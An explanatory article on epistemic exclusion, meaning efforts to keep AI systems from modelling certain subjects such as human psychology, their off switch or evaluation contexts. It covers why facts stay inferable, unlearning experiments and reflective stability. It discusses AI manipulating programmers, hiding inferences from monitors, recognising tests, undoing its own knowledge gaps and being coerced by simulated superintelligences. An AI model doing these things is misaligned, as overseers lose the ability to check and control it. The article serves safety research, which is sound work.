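# Distorting an AI's world model to keep it from considering certain things: brittleness and side effects

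## What does it mean to keep an AI from considering something?

Most work on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe concerns what a system aims at or what it may do, but a smaller group of proposals concerns what it knows. These proposals leave part of reality out of the system's model of the world, or put something false in its place, so that the system never considers certain dangerous plans. Researchers have wanted to remove knowledge of such things as human psychology, the system's own off switch, the science behind weapons, and the fact that a given task is a test. Much of the theoretical work dates from the 2010s and was written with very powerful future systems in mind. Newer experimental work studies language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots.

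### World models and plans

A world model is what a system has learned about how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict events and the results of its actions. People have world models too. For example, a traveller knows that her gate closes at 9:40, that the bus to the airport takes 40 minutes, or 70 in the rush hour, and that security takes another 30. She wants to catch her flight, so she allows for the rush hour and leaves at 8:00. If her knowledge of the rush hour were removed and nothing else changed, she would still want to catch the flight and still add up the minutes correctly, but she would leave at 8:30 and reach the gate half an hour after it closed.

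A world model can be written as a function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when an agent takes action a in state s. A goal is a score U over outcomes. The agent plans by searching for the actions whose outcomes, as predicted by P, score best on U. *General agents contain world models* (2025) states that "planning uses a world model and a goal to determine a policy", where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Editing P can therefore change what the agent does even if U stays the same.

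Some AI systems have no separate part designed as a world model; training shapes their behaviour directly. The same paper gives a reason to think that capable ones acquire a model anyway. It proves, for idealised environments that the agent can observe in full, that any agent good enough at a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model, and that an outsider could reconstruct this model from the agent's choices. For an agent that can achieve all goals up to a depth n (roughly, how much planning ahead a goal demands), the error of the reconstruction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the depth halves it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, and to agents that see only part of their environment. So even a capable system that nobody deliberately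 gave a world model probably has one that could be distorted. The theorem doesn't show where in the policy the information is, so the model may or may not have a separate part for each subject.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of model, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. No model captures everything, just as a traveller can take a bus without knowing anything about its gearbox. This kind of ignorance arises because the knowledge isn't needed or the evidence isn't available. The proposals discussed here, by contrast, would keep an AI ignorant of something that it could learn and would often find useful.

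### Epistemic exclusion

The general term for such a restriction is "epistemic exclusion." It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote much of Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines it as a limitation that keeps an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to a class of models that can't reach the best achievable accuracy. Yudkowsky's examples are what is in a basement and whether 333 is a prime number.

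The definition allows for degrees. An AI with a crude model of human beings is under an epistemic exclusion just as much as an AI with no model of them, provided that it could have had a better one. The definition also requires the exclusion to be reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to inspect and change itself would choose to keep it. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had investigated how to achieve that. He thought the practical standard might be lower than the definition suggests. Someone who wants an AI not to model people in too much detail is trying to prevent a particular harm, and a partial exclusion may be enough to prevent it, without making the AI perfectly ignorant of the excluded subject and perfectly knowledgeable about everything else.

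### Five ways to intervene

The traveller can fail to account for rush hour and miss her plane in at least five ways, each of which has a counterpart in AI. She may never have been told about rush hour. She may use a single average time for each bus route, which leaves her no way to represent rush hour. Someone may have given her a false timetable. She may know about rush hour but follow an instruction to plan as though today were Sunday. Or she may know about it, but something stops her from thinking of it when she sets her alarm.

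The most direct way to keep an AI from considering a subject is data filtering, which means removing text on that subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) treats filtering as a safeguard for open-weight language models, which need protection that survives tampering because anyone can download and modify them. Developers can also withhold far more than a single topic. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at Google's DeepMind and at MIRI, suggested in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that an AI trained in a virtual environment would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

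A designer can instead let the data in and limit the kinds of model that the AI may form from it. Suppose an AI may represent its operators only through tallies of what they do. It could record that an operator rejects one plan in ten, and which sorts of plan she rejects, but it could not represent her reasons, moods or blind spots. Yudkowsky's main example of an epistemic exclusion works like this.

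A developer can try to keep a model from considering something by putting an implanted belief in its place, which is a falsehood the model has been trained to treat as true. For instance, a developer might train a model on invented laboratory reports in which a dangerous procedure never works. *Message to Any Future AI* describes a related method that relies on persuasion rather than control of the training. Its "AI Easter eggs" are texts left for a future AI to find, meant to make it suspect that it lives in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, and that the simulation is a test of its benevolence. An AI that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to behave well even when it seems to have escaped all control.

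Designers can also leave an AI's knowledge of the real world intact and alter only its planning world, the model in which it evaluates its actions. An agent could know that its off switch works and still rate every plan as if pressing the switch did nothing, so guarding the switch would not improve a plan's rating. Yudkowsky describes a looser variant, "domaining", in a list of design principles he wrote as part of a work of fiction, reprinted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Under this principle, an AI keeps its subjects separate and does not draw on its model of its operators while working out how to build a machine part.

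The last method acts on the system as it runs. A language model represents the things it is dealing with as patterns of internal activity. An engineer who finds the pattern that goes with "this is a test" can try to subtract it during a test to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested and not in real use. The model still has the knowledge but computes without it. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* lists a detector of the same general type among the components of a future system. It would detect when an AI began to model a distant civilization and shut the attempt down.

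All five act on the world model or on how the system uses it, unlike two more familiar kinds of safeguard. For example, an AI might talk a programmer into approving a bad design. Its makers can change its goals so that deceiving the programmer lowers its score. They can block its outputs with a filter that reads each message and stops the manipulative ones. Or they can keep the AI from having a model of the programmer good enough to tell which message would work. The penalty fails if its definition of deception has a loophole, the filter fails if a manipulative message looks innocent, and the exclusion fails if the AI works out the programmer's weak spots anyway. Since they fail differently, a cautious designer might want all three, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists limits on goals, on knowledge and on contact with the outside world together.

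The line between keeping an AI from considering something and changing its goals is a little blurred. An exclusion that an AI would choose to keep partly reflects the AI's preferences. And an agent that plans as though its off switch did nothing may behave exactly like an agent that does not care about the switch. The difference is where engineers make the change, in the world model or in the goals, which affects what can go wrong.

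### The behaviorist genie

Most of the motives for epistemic exclusion apply to an imagined AI called a behaviorist genie. It would understand matter and technology extremely well but would model minds, possibly including its own, using only a short approved list of model types. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope, as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, in whose heyday talk about people's inner mental states was disreputable. Arbital lists five separate but partly overlapping aims for the restriction.

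Two of the five are moral. The genie should not create simulated people who might suffer, and it should not contain suffering minds among its own processes. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mindcrime". It can arise from ordinary prediction. An AI that needs to predict a person accurately has a reason to model that person in more detail, and at some level of detail the model may itself be a person, though a different one from the original. An efficient AI might compute with probabilities over many possible versions of somebody instead of simulating individuals one at a time, but that may still involve enough person-like computation to produce experience. Everyday tasks can also require modeling people. Arbital's entry on mindcrime points out that even following the directions on a toaster oven means working out what the person who wrote them had in mind. The Earth's population doesn't limit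 the harm, since an AI might consider a great many hypothetical versions of each human being.

The AI's own workings raise the same worry. The most efficient program for allocating memory across a cluster of computers might happen to be an agent that reflects on itself. An AI weighing changes to its own design might run, and then discard, large numbers of conscious versions of itself. Yudkowsky proposed an alternative remedy called a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for a given program. Always returning "don't know" would be safe but useless, so the test must also clear some quite complex programs, such as an acceptable model of a human being, and finding such a test looks very hard. Asking an AI to solve the problem doesn't avoid the risk, because an AI that tries to predict what people would conclude about consciousness after long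 thought may well simulate people to do it. The behaviorist approach allows only a narrow class of models, chosen beforehand, that almost certainly have no feelings.

Nobody can say which computations are conscious, so it is hard to judge how much weight this deserves. Phil Goetz, a commenter on the entry, complained that it shifts between "sapient" and "sentient" as if they were the same property, when the issue depends on which one gives a being moral standing. He has a point, because the standard covers every mammal if sentience is enough, while on his reading the AI itself already qualifies if intelligence is enough, whether or not it models people.

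Another of the five aims, keeping an AI from manipulating its programmers, needs no theory of consciousness. A good psychological model helps an AI deceive people reliably because it captures which mistakes they make, which loopholes they overlook and how they respond to different approaches. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small design change away from one that uses the model against them. They add that such a model makes an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and the human reviewers like the result. If the AI knows a great deal about what reviewers like, the design may only look good, and they compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the material. The reviewers' approval is better evidence of a good design if the AI knows only about transit. Keeping the AI ignorant of people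 does not remove the problem altogether, because developers who keep debugging until the outputs please them will gradually favour systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the one inside a system that models its judges.

The genie should also avoid modelling distant superintelligences, hypothetical alien minds far more capable than any human, because an accurate enough model of a hostile one might manipulate or blackmail the AI that contains it. According to Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, no known task for a genie requires thinking about them. Yudkowsky kept this restriction in the later list from his fiction, where he treats a ban on modelling minds in general as a convenient broader rule that also covers hostile ones.

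An AI that cannot model minds well, including AI minds, has less to go on if it tries to redesign itself, so the restriction also makes self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". The benefit of limiting self-improvement is that people continue to understand the system. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that runs on algorithms its builders know, under continuous human monitoring, and explains that several hard safety problems, including reflective stability, become much simpler for such an AI. The builders give up whatever capability self-improvement would have brought, and nobody knows how much that is. Leaving out the ability to self-modify may also not prevent something equivalent. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, for example, but they built calculators to do arithmetic that brains do badly.

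### What the genie could do and what it would lose

The case for the behaviorist genie is that much valuable work requires physics and chemistry but very little psychology. Arbital's entry on task-directed AI gives the example of inventing and deploying nanotechnology. People would choose the tasks, so the AI would not have to foresee what humanity wants in the long run. In the discussion under that entry, a defender of genies in general argues that an AI might be able to make a burrito with few side effects while having no idea what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. On this view, the behaviorist genie is one of "fairly few open candidates" for an AI whose limits make it safer to build but still leave it capable of changing the world's situation.

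According to Arbital's entry, this restriction is very severe, and such a genie would still need most of the other safety work, including the work on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. An AI that may not understand cognitive science, other minds, its programmers or itself loses several obvious ways of finding out what people want, even when it is following a single command. "Cure cancer", for example, has the unspoken condition that the patients should survive, along with many others that a listener infers from knowing people. The entry leaves open whether some other kind of genie would be easier to build, and whether any class of models is detailed enough to be useful but limited enough to be safe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on the entry, doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of effectiveness for safety.

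Kumar and Garrabrant favour more research on AI without models of people, but they acknowledge difficulties with it. Several prominent safety methods depend on human modelling, including value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they say and do. Without such models, a team has to find another way to specify each useful task exactly, and exact specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Some information about people also gets in regardless, since a transit network is built for human passengers and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of its designer. They advise deciding early whether modelling people is a good idea, because it is important to do it very well if it is and best not to do it at all if it isn't.

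### Two objections

The first objection is that such restrictions are brittle. Facts are entangled, meaning that some can be inferred from others, so a capable system may work out what its makers left out. Or it may develop a stand-in model, an internal structure that serves the same function as the forbidden model but isn't recognisable as one.

Keeping an AI from considering something can have harmful side effects even if the restriction works. An AI that cannot represent something cannot protect it either, so a genie with only a crude model of people might hurt them during an engineering job without recognizing the harm. The distortion may also spread and impair the AI's judgement on matters its designers never meant to affect.

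## Can one subject be cut out of a world model without damaging the rest?

The brittleness objection starts from the premise that most facts are evidence about many others. One fact is evidence about another if the two tend to vary together. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, for example, because pavements are mostly dry when it hasn't rained. So a designer who deletes one fact from an AI's world model leaves many clues to it behind.

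In the entry that defines epistemic exclusion, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement, or a very good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime.

### The basement and the number 333

Photographs and floor plans of the basement are easy to keep out of the AI's data, but the basement's contents affect the rest of the house. A freezer or a workshop changes the electricity bill, the noise in the hall, what the owner buys and how often he goes downstairs. The AI still has to predict all of these, and it will do so better if it forms some internal quantity that tracks what they have in common. Nobody labelled this quantity "basement", and it may look nothing like a room with objects in it, but it functions as a model of the basement. Yudkowsky thought that many naive attempts at an exclusion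 would probably end with the AI building a stand-in model like this. Training for accuracy could produce one even if the AI had no wish to find out about the basement.

The mathematician has a harder time. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and anyone who checks sums by "casting out nines" can quickly see that 333 is divisible by 9. The method replaces a number with the sum of its digits. It works because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of 9, so 333 = 3 × 99 + 3 × 9 + (3 + 3 + 3), and every part is a multiple of 9. The mathematician would have to overlook this method for 333 while still using it for 332 and 334.

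She would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111, or 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the result would show her two factors of 333. She could not pack 333 eggs into boxes of three, find the factors of 666, or count the primes between 330 and 340. Each of these would need its own ban, and each ban would also block any calculation that includes the banned step, such as 3 × 111 + 1.

Facts about a house give only uncertain evidence for one another. A high electricity bill may come from a freezer or an electric heater, so an AI that loses one clue becomes a little less sure. Arithmetic facts follow from one another exactly, so a single remaining method is enough to find the factors of 333 with certainty. There are infinitely many such methods, so a list of bans can never be complete. A programmer could easily write a calculator that refuses to print anything about whether 333 is prime, but that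 would only filter its output, and the calculator could still work out the answer.

### What it costs to cut a link

If a subject is only loosely linked to the rest of the model, a compromise is possible, and a small invented example lets us calculate the damage it does. Suppose the forbidden basement contains a pump that is on half the time. A hum, a damp floor and a high electricity bill are signs of the pump that reach the rest of the house. Each sign appears 90% of the time when the pump is on and 10% of the time when it is off. The signs are independent given the state of the pump, so a hum is evidence of a high bill only because both are connected to the pump.

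The AI notices the hum and the damp floor and has to predict the bill. Both signs appear together with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the pump is on, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is off. The two states were equally likely to begin with, so

P(pump on | hum, damp) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988

P(high bill | hum, damp) = 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

The first line is the forbidden fact. The designers might try to avoid it by deleting the pump from the model and letting the AI learn directly from old bills. It would learn that the bill is high 89% of the time when both signs are present, 50% when only one is, and 11% when neither is. A table of these percentages doesn't include the pump, but in this house the chance of a high bill always equals 0.1 + 0.8 × P(pump on). Anyone with the table can therefore subtract 0.1 from 0.89 and divide by 0.8 to recover 0.988, the probability that the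 pump is on when both signs are present. The table is a stand-in model, and the AI cannot predict the bill this well without one.

A larger model would probably form something even closer to a representation of the pump. With ten such signs instead of two, a full table has 1,024 rows, but the right prediction depends only on how many signs are present. A system with limited memory will tend to store the count instead of the table, and the count contains all the information the ten signs give about the pump.

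If the designers also forbid stand-ins, they have to cut the link between the signs and the bill, and the prediction falls back to 50%. Averaged over every combination of hum and damp, this loses about 0.41 bits of information per bill, where one bit is the answer to a fifty-fifty question such as whether the next bill will be high. The designers could instead cut only part of the link, letting the AI use the hum but not the damp floor.

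| Signs the AI may use (both present) | Chance that the pump is on | Chance of a high bill | Average information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hum and damp floor | 98.8% | 89% | none |
| Hum only | 90% | 82% | 0.09 bits |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0.41 bits |

Anyone who wants an epistemic exclusion faces this dilemma. If the AI stays fully accurate about everything else, it forms a stand-in model of the excluded subject. If the designers forbid the stand-in, the AI's other predictions get worse. They can compromise, but in this house every improvement in the forecast of the bill also reveals more about the pump.

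The strength of the entanglement argument depends on how tightly the subject is connected to everything else. If each sign matched the pump 55% of the time instead of 90%, hum and damp together would raise the chance of a high bill from 50% to about 51%. Cutting the link would then lose roughly 0.0001 bits of information, a negligible amount and nearly 3,000 times less than before.

### How tangled is the world?

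Yudkowsky had made a general case for entanglement years earlier in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), an essay about lying. He imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or isn't worn enough, and the liar can't guard against this because he doesn't know what geologists know. Lies also require more lies. A man who invents a business trip to negotiate with a major client may need another lie when his friend wants to ring and thank the boss for including him.

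The designers of an exclusion are in a similar position to the liar. They have to anticipate every way the system could infer the forbidden fact, and the system may know more of those ways than they do. The essay adds that silence carries fewer of these risks than an outright lie. If the same holds for AI, a gap in the training data should be easier to maintain than an implanted belief, which has to agree with everything else the system knows.

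The essay doesn't claim that a clever enough mind could infer everything from anything. Such a mind might infer the laws of physics from a pebble, but not the Earth's countries or their politics. A penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ m/s², but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails, because quantum uncertainty and thermal noise are far larger than the effect.

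Some readers thought even this overstated the case. One commenter objected that electromagnetic and nuclear forces hold a pebble together and gravity hardly matters inside it, so a nearly identical pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity. Another said people get away with blatant lies all the time because hardly anyone checks. In a follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky reports that a geologist disputed his example, saying that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so geologists couldn't tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble.

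The objection that nobody checks is less reassuring when the fact is being hidden from an AI that has a lot of data and can keep checking. The objections about pebbles are stronger. If a fact leaves no trace in the evidence a system has, no amount of intelligence will recover it, so the exclusion will hold.

### Language models that infer what nobody told them

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can combine scattered hints during training, without writing out any reasoning, to infer a fact that its training data never states. The concern was that a developer censoring dangerous knowledge might delete every statement of a hazardous fact but leave hints to it in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

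In their best-known experiment, the researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on documents giving distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no document said so. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away and the researchers added noise to the distances, so no single document gave the answer. They then asked the model which city it was, without showing it any of the documents. Over ten training runs with five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, although none of the new training data concerned food.

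This resembles the basement puzzle on a small scale. The training rewarded the model only for getting distances right, and it learned where the place was because that helped. The model came to treat "City 50337" as Paris and connected it to what it had already learned about France.

Other tasks gave similar results. Some models saw only individual coin flips and were tested on whether they had learned the coin's bias. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. From the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could identify which of the two coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down its definition. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents into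 GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it reason step by step, it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. They concluded that the models had probably made the inferences during training, where people would find them hard to monitor because the models never write them down.

These results have limits. Performance varied with the wording of the questions, and it was poor when the hidden structure was a mixture of two unnamed functions. The training documents also contained only hints, whereas hints in ordinary data are mixed with a vast amount of irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and both are now far behind the best systems, so their failures in 2024 are weak evidence about what a system could infer today.

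Models have had mixed success at identifying a chatbot from its replies after training only on descriptions of it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained two models on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed each model replies in one of these styles, presented as its own, and asked its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no replies. It failed with the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give the name Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

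In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. A version already trained on the description of Axolotl reached 50% after four stages, while a version without that training needed seven. So a description left in the training data can make a model quicker to adopt the described behaviour, even if the data contains no examples of it.

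Models can also infer facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which Betley and colleagues trained models only to choose the riskier of two options. In some circumstances, these models then described themselves as risky, although nobody had told them so.

These hidden facts were all simple: a city, a number, a name or a habit. None of the experiments had a model rebuild a whole subject, such as virology, from traces in other subjects. In another case, the traces seem to have been too faint. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained on historical text up to that year, and tests it and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models' predictions began to get worse around the date their training text ended, and were worse overall for later events. Books and newspapers from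 before 1913 discuss at length the empires, inventions and quarrels that shaped the following decades, but these models could not infer the events from them. Part of the drop may come from changes in vocabulary, and a more capable model might guess more. Still, some later events probably left no usable trace in earlier writing.

### Removing a fact along with its supports

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, has measured both sides of the dilemma. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, along with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. A model made to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child can easily deduce it if it still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Wu and colleagues call a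 fact "deeply" unlearned only if it can't be deduced from the remaining facts using those rules.

There is usually more than one way to stop a fact from being deduced. Forgetting either Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father would block the deduction about Wyatt, and for more than half of the facts in the data set, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. Wu and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on four language models. The methods were good at removing the target fact, but they either left it deducible from other facts or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts to remove just one. They worked somewhat better on the larger models.

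Real-world facts are rarely linked by strict rules, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extended the test to looser links. A model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Someone's position as chief executive may be inferred from the meetings they attend and the decisions they sign. The researchers collected the related facts a model still held after unlearning and asked a strong language model to infer the missing one. They found that the usual tests overestimate how much a model has forgotten, and that even related facts in which the model had little confidence could reveal the missing fact.

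Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to find how little they could remove to make a model forget a fact. They chose 100 target facts about Harry Potter characters, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same father. For each target, they searched for the chains of other facts that support it. Then they compared removing the target alone, removing it with all of its supports, and removing it with a "minimum cut", which takes out as little support as possible while breaking every chain they had found. The results below are for one of the five unlearning methods, which also retrains the model on material it should keep. A score of 0 for broken chains means that the supporting chains are as strong as before, and 1 means that all of them are broken. "Nearby answers" are the model's answers about 30 facts close to each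 target.

| Facts removed | Gemma 4: chains broken | Gemma 4: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen 3.5: chains broken | Qwen 3.5: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Target and all supports | 0.999 | 19.6% | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 0.883 | 89.1% |

On Gemma, removing all the supports broke nearly every chain and ruined most of the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage but left many chains partly intact. Qwen did much better, losing little nearby knowledge in a fairly thorough cut. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed for either model under any of the methods, as expected if damage spreads along the links between facts. But with two of the methods, removing all the supports reduced Gemma's score on a reasoning test to zero.

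These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical fact, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting chains. They also measured whether a model still holds the supporting facts, not whether it would combine them on its own. In other ways the test was too easy. When the researchers cut 200 facts out of Qwen instead of 50, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because their search had missed more of the chains. A subject like human psychology contains far more than 200 facts. A model's answers also don't reveal all of the chains, so an engineer who blocked only the ones mentioned there would miss many others. The number of valid chains the researchers found rose from 828 to 1,376 when they decoded names that were present in Gemma's internal activity but absent from its answers.

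### Good enough exclusions

Yudkowsky did not think his puzzles settled the matter, because a partial exclusion may be enough. In the house with the pump, an AI that uses only the hum is 90% sure that the pump is on and still predicts the bill fairly well. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the owner was worried about. If a burglar could exploit near-certainty about the pump but not a good guess, the partial exclusion is enough.

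The purpose also determines how much harm a stand-in model does. A stand-in that predicts the programmers as well as the original model did is just as dangerous if the aim is to keep the AI from manipulating them. If the aim is to keep the AI from creating simulated people who suffer, the harm depends on the kind of computation it runs. A table of how often people accept certain offers presumably feels nothing, even if it predicts them well, but a detailed simulation of a person is just as likely to suffer under an unfamiliar label.

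Excluding a subject does the least damage when it has only weak links to everything else the AI has to predict. Distant alien civilizations are the clearest case that Yudkowsky mentions. No known observation on Earth depends on what they are like, so an AI that never models them should predict bills, bridges and chemical reactions as well as before. Arbitrary details are similar. A randomly generated password leaves almost no trace outside the places where somebody stored it, and once those are gone the AI has nothing to infer it from.

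Dangerous science is much harder to separate, since it shares its methods and most of its facts with ordinary biology and chemistry, though experiments with filtered training data suggest that removing it sometimes does acceptably little damage to the rest. Excluding people altogether would be harder still. Timetables, prices and nearly every sentence in a language model's training data depend on what people want, so a system that predicts those things well has some model of people. Yudkowsky, however, writes only of not modelling humans "in too much detail", and the detail may be fairly easy to give up. A transport planner, for example, can forecast the rush hour from passenger counts without knowing what any passenger is thinking.

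## Would a capable AI leave the gap in its knowledge alone?

An exclusion may work when engineers install it and fail later. The traveller whose timetable leaves out the rush hour might infer it from a few slow journeys or notice the stub of a torn-out page. An AI can likewise keep learning, and an advanced one might also inspect and change its own workings. The exclusion then lasts only if the AI cannot undo it or does not want to.

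### Reflective stability

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can rewrite its own code or build a successor, it will only produce an agent that thinks similarly in that respect. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable in this sense. It would refuse a change that made it care about staples, because the changed AI would make fewer paperclips. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives a human example. Gandhi turns down a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the killings and objects to them now.

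An agent can approve of its own design and still be unstable. Yudkowsky's example is a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score is good enough. Suppose 90 points are good enough. The satisficer expects another satisficer to reach 90, so it is willing to build one. But it also expects at least 90 from a maximizer, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan, so it may turn itself into a maximizer the first time it rewrites itself.

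Goals tend to be stable because an agent uses its current goals to judge every proposed change, including a change to those goals. It judges changes to its beliefs the same way, and an AI that aims to make paperclips can usually make more of them if its beliefs are more accurate. So an AI has a built-in reason to defend its goals but usually no reason to defend a gap in its world model.

### Pressures to close the gap

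Training is one source of pressure to fill the gap. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) points out that a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, which training detects and corrects. Reality doesn't correct goals in this way, since an AI with a bad goal may behave well in every situation that comes up in training. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. The same point counts against exclusions, because they put the safeguard in the AI's beliefs, which training keeps correcting. But this pressure is limited, because developers choose the training data and can stop the training, and training doesn't correct a gap that never causes a wrong prediction.

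True beliefs are also useful for almost any goal. Suppose the traveller sees that a page is missing and thinks there is a 10% chance that today's buses are slow. She values the sleep she would lose by leaving early at £10, and missing the flight would cost her £200. If she can't find out more, she should leave early, because leaving late has an expected cost of 0.1 × £200 = £20. If she can ring the bus company for free, she will leave early only if the buses are slow. That lowers her expected cost from £10 to 0.1 × £10 = £1, so the call is worth £9 to her. Free information can't lower the expected score of an agent that uses it well, because the agent could always ignore it. The exception is when merely having the information does harm.

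She rings only because she noticed the missing page. If the timetable had been false but looked complete, she would have seen no reason to check. An AI's general interest in true beliefs is therefore unlikely to undermine an exclusion until the AI has some sign that a gap exists.

An AI can find signs of the gap by inspecting itself. If it debugs its own reasoning, it will look for places where it stalls or does worse than it should. A block on certain thoughts will look like any other fault, and the obvious response is to repair it.

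### The threat from distant superintelligences

Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should not think about alien superintelligences is a good test of these pressures, because the subject has few links to anything the AI observes. Besides manipulation and blackmail, he worried about an attack on the AI's beliefs about where it is.

An AI built to do what its programmers really want might receive keystrokes, infer that certain people typed them, and try to serve those people. Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), describes how a being in another part of the universe could exploit this inference. It would simulate many AIs so similar to ours that our AI could not tell whether it was one of them. If there were a million simulations, and our AI thought it was equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it would give itself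 a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the original. It would then conclude that the keystrokes most probably came from whatever source the simulator had chosen, and it would serve that source instead of its programmers.

The harm comes from our AI's own model of the distant being, so no signal has to travel between them. Our AI reasons that the being knows AIs like ours are trying to predict it, and that it gains if they expect simulations. Under what Yudkowsky calls a logical decision theory, an agent chooses as though its choice also determined what accurate predictors expect of it. A being that reasons this way would run the simulations, so our AI expects them and changes its beliefs accordingly. Running them would take few resources compared with what the being could gain, which is control over everything our AI could ever reach. The being would prefer to make our AI expect simulations without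 running any, but a commenter on Arbital argues that a good enough predictor would not be fooled, so the being would really have to run them.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about what causes its sense data, treating itself as one part of the physical world.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care what happens in our part of the universe.
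- Its goals refer to its surroundings in such a way that someone who changes its beliefs about them can redirect what it does.

Yudkowsky concludes that any AI short of a full sovereign should probably not think about distant superintelligences at all, since this attack is only one of many such thoughts would make possible. Excluding these thoughts removes the second condition. A designer could work on the third instead, and he also advises caution about designs in which a false belief is enough to cause a catastrophe. A stop switch that acts directly on the AI is safer in this respect, because the programmers can press it whatever the AI believes about who they are.

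The same trick might also make an AI safer. Rolf Nelson earlier suggested that a friendly AI could use simulations to influence a hostile one, and the "AI Easter eggs" in *Message to Any Future AI* rely on a similar uncertainty.

Paul Christiano, who evidently wrote several of the unsigned comments on Arbital, thinks it is futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can imagine. He is more hopeful about building AIs that learn well. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but after the first hundred it should have learned that it isn't in one. According to another comment, this only works on false beliefs. If somebody really is running a million copies, the AI's belief may be correct, and experience won't remove it.

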